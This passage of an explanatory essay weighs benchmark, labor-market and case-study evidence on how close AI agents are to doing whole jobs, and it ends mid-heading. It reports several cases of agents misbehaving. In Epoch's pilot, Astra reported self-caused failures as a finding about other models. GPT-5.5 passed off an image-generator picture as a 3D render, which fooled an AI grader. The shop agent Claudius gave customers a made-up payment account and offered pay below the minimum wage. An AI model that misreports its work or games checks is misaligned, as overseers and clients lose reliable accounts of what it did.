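Forecasters have extended the trend to predict when AI will automate whole professions. Even if the trend continues, it predicts success only on tasks like METR's.

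### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's researchers listed several ways in which their tasks differ from ordinary jobs, and Witkin builds much of his critique on that list. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgment. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to economize on a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. These features make the tasks easier to score, but much of an always-on agent's work lacks them. An agent arranging a house move has to deal with a landlord, a van company and a budget, and if it gives notice on the wrong apartment, it may be unable to withdraw the notice.

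METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons in other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. The horizons showed similar exponential growth but differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so the same agent might manage days of work in one field and minutes in another.

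The November update has more direct evidence on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results depend on METR's idea of good work, and its staff, who design tests professionally, are demanding judges. Still, the first result is striking for models that can supposedly complete a week of programming. One likely reason is that companies train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check each answer. They cannot easily do the same for tasks where success is a matter of opinion.

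OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed at real internal tasks. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Despite this large improvement, the agents still failed more than half of these tasks, which are far shorter than a work week. They also succeeded much more often at tasks that involved monitoring a training run (79%) than at those that involved writing code for running finished models (25%).

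Naam argues from such figures that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do. After adjusting OpenAI's data for unclear or impossible requests, he estimates that its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that Google's do so on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI's agents and 41 times as long for Google's. He also thinks the gap is widening.

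The gap is probably real, though perhaps smaller than Naam suggests. His METR figure is an extrapolation from general benchmark scores, because METR hadn't yet measured the newest models. Some of the gap also comes from how task length is measured, since OpenAI's researchers already know their projects and METR's contractors are new to their tasks. If familiarity accounts for a factor of ten, a factor of three or four remains. Researchers may also give agents the jobs they least want to do, which could raise or lower the success rate. A buyer should still expect an agent's horizon on ordinary work to be a fraction of the horizon on METR's chart.

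### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than have an even chance on each. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when the same or a similar task is repeated, and two common measures of it can make one agent look very different. Researchers write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, and pass^k for the chance of success in all *k*. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, then

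pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (pass@5) and a 17% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5). A company advertising the agent would naturally prefer pass@5, which is a fair measure if someone can pick out the successful attempt. Pass^5 matters more to a freelancer whose agent sends an invoice every week, because each invoice goes to a real client.

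Both measures depend on how the failures are distributed. For example, three agents might each succeed half the time overall and get three tries at every task.

| Pattern of success | At least one success in three | Success in all three |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance on every task | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| A third always, a third never, a third at 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Half of the tasks always, half never | 50% | 50% |

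The middle row resembles GPT-5's results. The last agent does no better when it retries a task, but it is the easiest to work with because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. An average success rate does not show this difference.

A group based at Princeton University has tried to measure reliability in more detail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 14 models on two benchmarks. One, GAIA, asks questions that require web searches and other tools. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service. They borrowed ideas from fields such as aviation, where engineers have long treated safety separately from average performance, and defined twelve measures in four groups:

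- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it still succeeds if someone rewords the request or a tool fails.
- Predictability: whether its confidence matches its chance of being right.
- Safety: whether it obeys its constraints, and how much harm its mistakes do.

They found that reliability had improved only slightly, even though newer models were considerably more accurate. An agent can learn to do harder tasks while still failing unpredictably at some easier ones. Predictability may be the most valuable of the four for an agent that works unsupervised, because an agent that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can stop and ask.

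The study came out in February 2026, before Sol, Astra and Opus 5.5, so it doesn't measure how reliable the current products are. Its two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, and they cover customer service and web research, which are fairly forgiving kinds of work. But the method would be easy to reuse. OpenAI could run a dot ten times on each of a hundred errands, reword some of the requests, and publish all the outcomes.

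### How small errors add up

Suppose an always-on agent takes 200 actions a day and gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a given day is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Over a 30-day month, the agent would make six errors on average, and its chance of making none would be about one in 400.

This calculation assumes that every error stands. An agent that notices and repairs a fraction *c* of its errors has a daily chance of an uncorrected error of

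1 − [1 − e(1 − c)]ⁿ

where *e* is the error rate for each action and *n* is the number of actions. If the agent in the example catches 90% of its errors, its daily risk falls from 18% to 2%, the same as if it had been right 99.99% of the time from the start. Learning to check its work can thus help an agent as much as a tenfold improvement in accuracy.

In METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill each step required. They attributed the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. For example, a programming agent that sees an error message can change its code and run it again.

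Many everyday errors produce no error message. If an agent files a receipt under the wrong client, the mistake may go unnoticed until tax time. Other errors can't be undone, such as telling one client what another pays. Asking the owner to approve risky actions catches some of these errors, but only if the owner reads the requests, and few people would read 200 a day carefully.

Real errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands an instruction on Monday may repeat the same mistake in 40 emails, then go a week without another. As a result, days without errors are more common than the formula predicts, and days with errors have many more of them.

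METR's figures for Mythos give a rough check on how much of its failure comes from accumulated slips. If slips at a steady rate were the only cause, the chance of success would halve with every additional 16 hours of work, and Mythos's 80% horizon would be about 5 hours 9 minutes. METR's estimate was 3 hours 6 minutes. Mythos therefore fails more often on shorter tasks than steady slips would explain, and the gap would be wider if its 50% horizon were above 16 hours. This is probably because Mythos can't do some tasks, whatever their length, just as GPT-5 could not do a third of the tasks around two hours long. Both horizons come from a fitted curve, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But if the explanation is right, better error-checking alone wouldn't make an agent dependable, because it still couldn't do some of the work.

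### What a long horizon shows about AGI

Mythos's result led people on social media to ask whether AI was "taking off". Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* discusses whether it was another step toward AGI. In the weak sense it clearly was, because an agent completing a task that takes a skilled programmer two days must keep track of its goal, remember what it has tried, and recover when a plan fails. An agent that could only imitate short stretches of human work would fail. Someone who accepts Sequoia's definition of AGI, the ability to figure things out, could reasonably cite a long horizon as evidence of AGI.

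METR's time horizon is much weaker evidence of generality. Nearly all of METR's tasks come from three related fields, and a model could reach a horizon of a year in those fields without being able to negotiate a lease. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that the original study had little to do with AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Horizons have since grown faster than METR's seven-month doubling trend implied, which weakens the claim about forecasts, but the claim about AGI still holds because faster growth on the same kinds of task doesn't make the tasks more varied. METR's newer tests of judgment begin to address this. Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, told MIT Technology Review that they were a welcome change but that much more work was needed.

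METR's method also can't detect continual learning. The agent attempts each task six times, but the runs are independent, so it can't use what it learned in earlier ones. A person who did the same job six times would get quicker and better at it. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, an agent could have a very long time horizon and still score zero for storing new memories.

The 50% horizon may not be the most relevant part of METR's data for products like dots and Duet, which mostly do short errands for their owners. Under METR's rule, forty one-hour errands count as a one-hour task done forty times, not as a forty-hour task. A model with a horizon of a work week has shown that it can sometimes complete one very long task, but its owner would also want to know how many of the forty errands it will get wrong and whether it will notice its mistakes.

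## Whether agents can do paid work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by its performance at paid work, so an obvious test is to give agents such work and check whether a client would accept the result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experts compare single pieces of work by models with those by professionals. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents whole freelance projects and judged the results as a client would. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab, has agents operate a computer to complete long chores.

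| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, with 220 in the graded set | 240 projects | 108 tasks |
| Time a person needs | 7 hours on average | 11.5 hours (median) | 1.6 hours (median) |
| Grader | Experts in the same occupation | Three trained evaluators, by majority | Mostly programs that check the final result |
| Standard | A professional's version | A freelancer's version | A list of checkpoints |
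| Best score at publication | 47.6% (October 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 20.6% (June 2026) |
| Later score | None in OpenAI's launch post for Astra | 15.8% (July 2026) | 72.6%, with partial credit (September 2026) |

### Single pieces of work

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, and recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. Graders from the same occupation saw the request and two or more unlabeled results, then ranked the results, which took over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on the 220 graded tasks and had three people judge every attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

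Claude Opus 4.1 did best on OpenAI's test. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Claude is a competitor's model, so favoritism seems unlikely.

The paper describes the best models as approaching the quality of experts, but the score counts ties as successes. If two equally good accountants competed and a fifth of the comparisons were ties, each would win or tie 60% of the time. Matching an expert therefore takes a score above 50%, and Opus, at 47.6%, was further from expert quality than it appears. The graders also agreed only 71% of the time, so taste must play a large part in the results.

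These models were released more than a year ago. OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly on GDPval until then, so current ones should do better. But OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no GDPval score for that model.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each freelancer supplied the brief, the input files and the finished work, and reported how many hours it took and what it cost. The projects include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis.

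An agent gets the brief and the files, and the evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its result as the commissioned work. To pass, the result must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version.

In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Other agents delivered corrupt files, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and a house whose appearance changed between 3D views. GDPval, published the same month, had a best score of 47.6%. Much of the gap is probably due to the choice of work, since RLI contains much more design, audio, video and 3D modeling.

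Agents have improved quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% of the projects (about 38). Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Some earlier reports gave Fable 16.1%, but according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that figure covered only the 218 projects Fable had attempted before American export controls interrupted the test.

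The agents also had much more support in the later test. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes an earlier setup with a limit of $30 per project, while the new one allows $50, or $150 for Fable because its tokens cost more. The new setup gives agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when they need one. A second agent criticizes each draft as a demanding client might, and the first agent revises it. The Center doesn't report how an older model performs with this support, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the models.

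Fable's score is far below "most economically valuable work", but RLI is an imperfect measure of that. Several of its features may make agents look worse than they are:

- The evaluators know which version is the freelancer's, which could prejudice them against the other.
- Nobody gave the projects to a second freelancer, who would presumably also fall short of the first one's work sometimes.
- RLI leaves out back-end programming because evaluators can't easily judge it on their web platform, and programming is one of the things agents do best.

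RLI also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with people. This probably makes agents look better.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers audited every result marked as a success, so undeserved passes should be rare, though they may have missed some undeserved failures. The small number of projects adds uncertainty. If we treat them as a random sample, a score of 15.8% is consistent with a true rate of about 12% to 21%.

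The July results also raise a problem for METR's time horizons, which are based on the assumption that tasks get harder for agents as they take people longer. On RLI, agents' success doesn't fall as human working time rises. Agents still can't transcribe music or playtest a live game, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A long time horizon in programming is therefore poor evidence that an agent can do a short design job.

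### Operating a computer

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to claim travel expenses. It must follow a guide, find the right amounts in messy receipts, match them with emails and bank records, and recover the employee's details from an old report. While it works, a new email changes what it should claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that it should ask the user about before submitting the claim.

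The tasks run on working copies of email, banking and other sites, so each agent starts with the same records. A separate AI model acts as the user and answers questions. Two people complete every task during development to confirm that it can be done, so the human baseline measures how long the tasks take, not how often a typical person succeeds. The project's annotators designed about 90% of the tasks, often after learning the software from tutorials, so an experienced accountant or architect might have chosen different ones.

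Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. With the best settings, Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. It had scored 83.5% on an updated version of the first OSWorld, where the typical task takes a person about two minutes.

The agents could usually click the right buttons and write working code. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on correcting mistakes. Unlike on RLI, success fell as tasks grew longer. None of the models in the paper's comparison completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

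Opus cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per finished task when failed attempts are included. The typical task takes a person about an hour and a half. The $350 doesn't include paying someone to check which tasks the agent finished.

### How scoring changes the verdict

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This isn't directly comparable to the 20.6% reported for Opus 4.8 three months earlier, because only Astra's score includes partial credit. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%, but even that isn't fully comparable, because OpenAI used a later release of the test and only the tasks that work without internet access. On the same tasks as Astra, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%.

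We can estimate how many tasks Astra finished, but only roughly. Let *C* be the share of tasks an agent fully completes, *u* its average credit on the rest, and *P* its partial score. Then

P = C + (1 − C) × u

and therefore

C = (P − u) / (1 − u)

For Opus 4.8, the published scores give a *u* of 43%. Astra's *u* is unknown, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Astra's average credit on unfinished tasks | Tasks it would have fully completed |
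|---|---|
| 43%, the same as Opus 4.8 | 52% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 70% | 9% |

The stronger models in the original study generally earned more credit on their unfinished tasks, so 52% is probably too high. Astra may well have completed more tasks than Opus 4.8, but OpenAI's figure doesn't prove it.

A client would usually care more about completed tasks than about partial credit, since an expense claim with 26 of 27 details right might still go to the wrong account. Partial credit helps researchers see whether an agent failed at the start or at the last step, and it is useful to a user who is happy to finish the job.

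Agents' Last Exam has the same problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields. Agents work with real software. Programs and AI judges then compare the results with reference answers the agents can't see. OpenAI gives Astra 59.3% and Fable 5 48.7%, but doesn't say what the percentages measure. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, Fable had a pass rate of 22.0% in June and a mean score of 40.5%. OpenAI's figure for Fable is much closer to the mean score, so Astra's 59.3% is probably a mean score too, and its pass rate could be much lower. OpenAI also gives Astra 41.4% on AutomationBench, but doesn't explain in the launch post how that test works.

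The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of score. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing RLI's human evaluators with an AI agent, adjusting its strictness until its verdicts matched theirs on older models. But the agent was far too generous to newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.25%. One project shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and submit realistic pictures of it, but it built a crude model and made the picture with an image generator. A grader has to open the 3D file to catch this, and agents still operate professional software badly.

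The most recent result comes from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested models on work that staff at Epoch AI, a research organization, do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Human experts graded the work against a detailed checklist. The best models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

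Epoch had an interest in making the test accurate, since it would benefit from automating its own chores. But the test covers one small organization, and Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks once models can do them makes the remaining score look worse. The 65% score therefore leaves out chart-making, which Epoch now partly automates.

### The difference between a task and a job

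A bookkeeper prepares accounts, but she also notices when a client stops sending receipts, calls to find out why, and decides whether the problem can wait. A test of preparing accounts from supplied receipts covers only part of her job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, RLI and a similar test and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can automate a profession. They still expect AI systems that score higher to be more useful.

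Much of the work that benchmarks leave out is finding out what to do. GDPval puts the full context in the request, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less of it. OSWorld 2.0 hides more of the necessary information, but only six of its 108 tasks test whether the agent asks the user a question at the right time.

Coordination is harder to test because it involves other people, who may be late, mistaken or annoyed. GDPval excludes work that requires communication between people, RLI excludes teamwork, and neither includes physical work. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks. Software agents might therefore be unable to do up to 40% of such a job. If the Charter's "economically valuable work" includes nursing and plumbing, even a perfect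 score on all these tests would not settle the question.

Someone also has to take responsibility for the work. If a bookkeeper files a false tax return, her client can refuse to pay, complain to her professional body or sue her. An agent has no license or reputation to lose, so a person generally has to check its work and answer for it. This requirement might remain even if agents became more accurate, because it depends on law and trust as well as ability.

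In *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said that clients' agents had posted job ads on the site for tasks they couldn't complete, but weren't having much success at hiring. Brown has a reason to tell such stories because Upwork earns money when clients hire people, but recognizing that a task is too difficult and looking for help is sensible behavior.

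An agent can save a lot of labor without being able to do a whole job. Suppose a professional lets an agent try first, reviews the result, and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. If the review takes *r* hours, the work takes her *h* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *w*, her expected time is

r + (1 − w) × h

For a seven-hour task with a one-hour review and a 50% success rate, her expected time is 4.5 hours, a saving of 36%. With the same review time, RLI's median task length of 11.5 hours and Fable's 15.8% success rate, it is about 10.7 hours, a saving of 7%. She saves time whenever the success rate *w* is greater than *r*/*h*, the review time divided by the task time. For the seven-hour task, that means a success rate above 14%. Firms can therefore have good reasons to buy an agent that fails most of the time, so sales figures alone are weak evidence that agents can replace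 workers.

Jobs may also change as agents take over parts of them. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) found that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and that some of these tasks become routine. For example, a marketer might start writing small programs, which a test based on the original job would not cover.

### What happens in firms and markets

Programming leaves detailed records, which makes it a good place to look for AI's effects. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that 802 developers were producing pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline rate. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

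These gains are large, but the two 2026 studies measure different stages of the work. More pull requests could mean more useful software, or the same amount in smaller pieces. A release is closer to something a customer would pay for, and the increase in releases is much smaller.

A simple calculation shows how both of Demirer and colleagues' figures could be true. An increase of 180% makes coding 2.8 times as fast, if we treat activity as speed. Let *s* be coding's share of the time needed for a release. If nothing else gets faster, releases speed up by a factor of

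1 / [(1 − s) + s / 2.8]

This equals 1.3 when *s* is about 36%. If the other 64% of the time goes to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers, even instant coding would raise the release rate by only about 56%. The calculation is crude, partly because the 180% is the top of a range, but it shows why a large improvement at one task can improve the whole job only modestly.

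Freelance markets might reveal an effect sooner, because a client who no longer needs a translator can stop posting jobs. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who studied about 2.3 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, ratings and job history also became weaker predictors of who got hired, and their hourly rate became a stronger one. The fall in demand is much smaller than we would expect if agents could already do most of this work to a client's satisfaction. The data predate Fable 5 and Astra, so the effect could be larger now.

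Simple work seems to be losing value faster than complex work. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Where experts used AI within an established profession, the volume of work grew by 72% and earnings rose by 22%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 joint study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from the message that people should learn to work with AI, but that message fits the test results, in which agents do well on defined tasks and need someone to manage the rest.

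Evidence from the wider economy is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market introduction, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But the economist Nick Bloom, who advises Upwork, says most firms reported little measurable impact in a recent survey of nearly 6,000 executives. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that American employers attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, though some employers may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

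### Whether adoption is simply slow

People who think agents are close to AGI can reply that the economy always takes time to absorb a new technology. Patwardhan and colleagues use this argument to justify testing models directly, noting that technologies such as electricity and computers often take years or even decades to spread because regulations, culture and procedures have to change too. Even if a perfect agent appeared tomorrow, employment figures would change little within a month.

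This is a good reason not to treat weak productivity figures as proof that agents lack ability. But it doesn't explain the failures on RLI or in Epoch's test, where agents could attempt the work without a company reorganizing first. Fable 5 had the files, the software and up to a day for each project, and still failed about 84% of them. It is also hard to blame the freelance figures entirely on slow adoption, since hiring for a single project takes little reorganization, although some clients may not have known what the agents could do.

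Epoch's experience suggests that a small organization can adopt AI quickly once the work is good enough. A bank would probably take longer because it needs audits, contracts and someone to take responsibility for the result. The quality of AI's work and these institutional requirements probably both limit adoption, to degrees that vary between organizations.

Gradual progress could also have sudden effects. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI had mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little evidence of abrupt jumps in a few. If an agent's work rises from 65% of the required quality to 95%, someone still has to check and correct it. A little more improvement could remove the need for corrections, and this might happen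 for many tasks at around the same time, in which case low adoption today would be a poor guide to adoption in two years.

To separate slow adoption from missing ability, researchers would need records that follow the same work over time:

| What to record | If adoption is the main obstacle | If ability is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Output at firms that keep the same model for a year | Rises as people reorganize their work | Soon levels off, then rises with a better model |
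| Share of the agent's work that clients accept unchanged | High wherever firms use the agent | Low even at experienced firms |
| Staffing at new firms with no old routines | Far fewer people for the same output | About as many people as at older firms |
| Time spent checking and repairing the agent's work | Mostly checks that find nothing wrong | Mostly repairs |

The acceptance rate would be the most useful of these, because it can be compared with test scores. A firm could randomly assign similar jobs to an agent or an employee, without telling the client which one did the work, and count refusals, revisions and later complaints. It should also count the jobs the agent abandons and the hours colleagues spend finishing them. The trial would have to last long enough for mistakes to be discovered, since a client may accept an agent's accounts in March and not find out until the following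 January that they were wrong.

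## Agents on open-ended work in the real world

In the tests of paid work, agents received a brief, the necessary files and a standard for the finished product. An agent told to run a shop or answer a research question gets much less. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who reviewed the year's evidence on AI progress, considers the gap between clean tasks and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Most of the evidence about that gap comes from case studies, in which someone gives an agent a real job and describes what happened.

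### How to read a case study

A case study is only one result, so it matters who chose it and whether we would have heard about a failure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that AI-written papers are cheap to produce. A developer can submit dozens to conferences, announce the one that gets in and never mention the rest. The makers of AI Scientist-v2 disclosed that they had entered three papers in a 2025 workshop and that one scored high enough for acceptance. Knowing that one in three succeeded is much more useful than knowing only that an AI wrote an accepted paper, though it would also help to know how many drafts the system had written.

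It also matters how often people stepped in, and why. Help counts against a claim about intelligence when it makes up for the agent's lack of judgment, as when a person cancels a shopkeeping agent's illegal contract. Carrying boxes for the agent doesn't count against the claim, because it only makes up for the lack of a body.

How well an agent did also depends on what counted as success, since an agent can succeed at opening a shop but fail at running it. Even a respected standard such as peer review can be unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. An AI-written paper may therefore be accepted because of luck rather than quality.

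### Shops and a café

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers in a messaging app. Andon's staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

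Claudius lost money. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

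Anthropic's December follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Claudius now ran on newer models and could always see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic found that requiring it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price was one of the most effective changes. A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model, so the chief executive shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

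Anthropic concluded that the two agents running the business still needed "a great deal of human support". They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions also changed and the customers had begun to tire of haggling. A new group of customers, reporters at the Wall Street Journal, talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

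Andon then moved on to businesses open to the public.

| Business | Agent's model | Starting budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | Lost money |
| Office shop, second phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Not stated | Few loss-making weeks by December |
| Andon Market, San Francisco (April 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | $60,000 left in September |
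| Andon Café, Stockholm (April 2026) | Google's Gemini | Over $21,000 | Under $5,000 left in May, still no profit in November |

Andon Market, a store in an upscale San Francisco shopping district, sells candles, books, games and snacks. Luna, the AI agent that manages it, found decorators, interviewed applicants and hired two clerks. In April, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which Andon's founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, an SFGate reporter visited on a sunny afternoon and found no other customers. The store's revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

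Luna's arithmetic may have been part of the problem. Bloomberg reported that it expected the shop to break even at about $500 a day, which is roughly $15,000 a month. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) gives the clerks' pay as $22 to $24 an hour, so two of them working full time would cost about $8,000 a month. Sales of $500 a day would therefore not quite cover rent and wages, even before the cost of stock.

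Based on the same figures, the shop appears to have lost more than the $40,000 missing from its budget. Five months of rent and wages would come to about $77,000, and the shop didn't sell nearly enough to make up the difference. Andon is presumably paying some of the bills from outside that budget. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon formally employs the clerks and guarantees their pay.

Luna's mistakes resemble Claudius's, although it runs on a newer model. Scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Luna kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put them on sale. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a stray coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. The clerk called Luna "a decent manager" that was flexible about time off, but said he felt almost as if he were running the store himself.

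*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how Luna, the AI manager, dealt with an employee who kept arriving late and leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written a staff handbook with rules for such cases, but the handbook disappeared from its memory, and for months it took no action. Luna did eventually follow the procedure and fire the employee, but it relied on people for the crucial information, since Andon's staff had to remind it that the handbook existed. It then recommended a replacement who had missed the first scheduled interview.

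The Stockholm café had a better start. Its agent, Mona, read the lease and listed urgent tasks, including registering the business and paying a $13,000 deposit. Within days it had posted job ads and scheduled interviews, and it later hired two baristas. It also charged a customer $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup $317 to name a pastry after it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported revenue of more than $4,000 in 14 days. If that includes these two deals, they made up almost a third of it.

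Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that most of the café's starting budget was gone by early May, though UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* attributes much of the spending to setup costs. The novelty seems to have worn off since. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café now makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

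Mona handled permits and utilities well but struggled to run a kitchen day to day. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then proposed cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays Andon's account that the baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". PC Gamer adds that Mona sometimes ordered far too much bread and sometimes none, leaving the café without sandwiches.

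A loss alone proves little about an agent, since many new shops and cafés run by people also lose money. There was also no shop with a human manager, on the same street and with the same budget, to compare against. The errors are better evidence, because almost anyone who had stood in the kitchen would have known about the stove. Axel Backlund, one of Andon's founders, has said that Luna can do each of a shopkeeper's tasks individually but may lack something more strategic.

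Andon says it opened the businesses to find out where agents fail, and it has been unusually open about what it found. But it also has a commercial interest in the experiments. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool, and in September Andon announced Pion, an agent intended to run any company autonomously. The experiments didn't use the strongest Claude models available, so a better model might have avoided some of the errors.

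### A business that never opened

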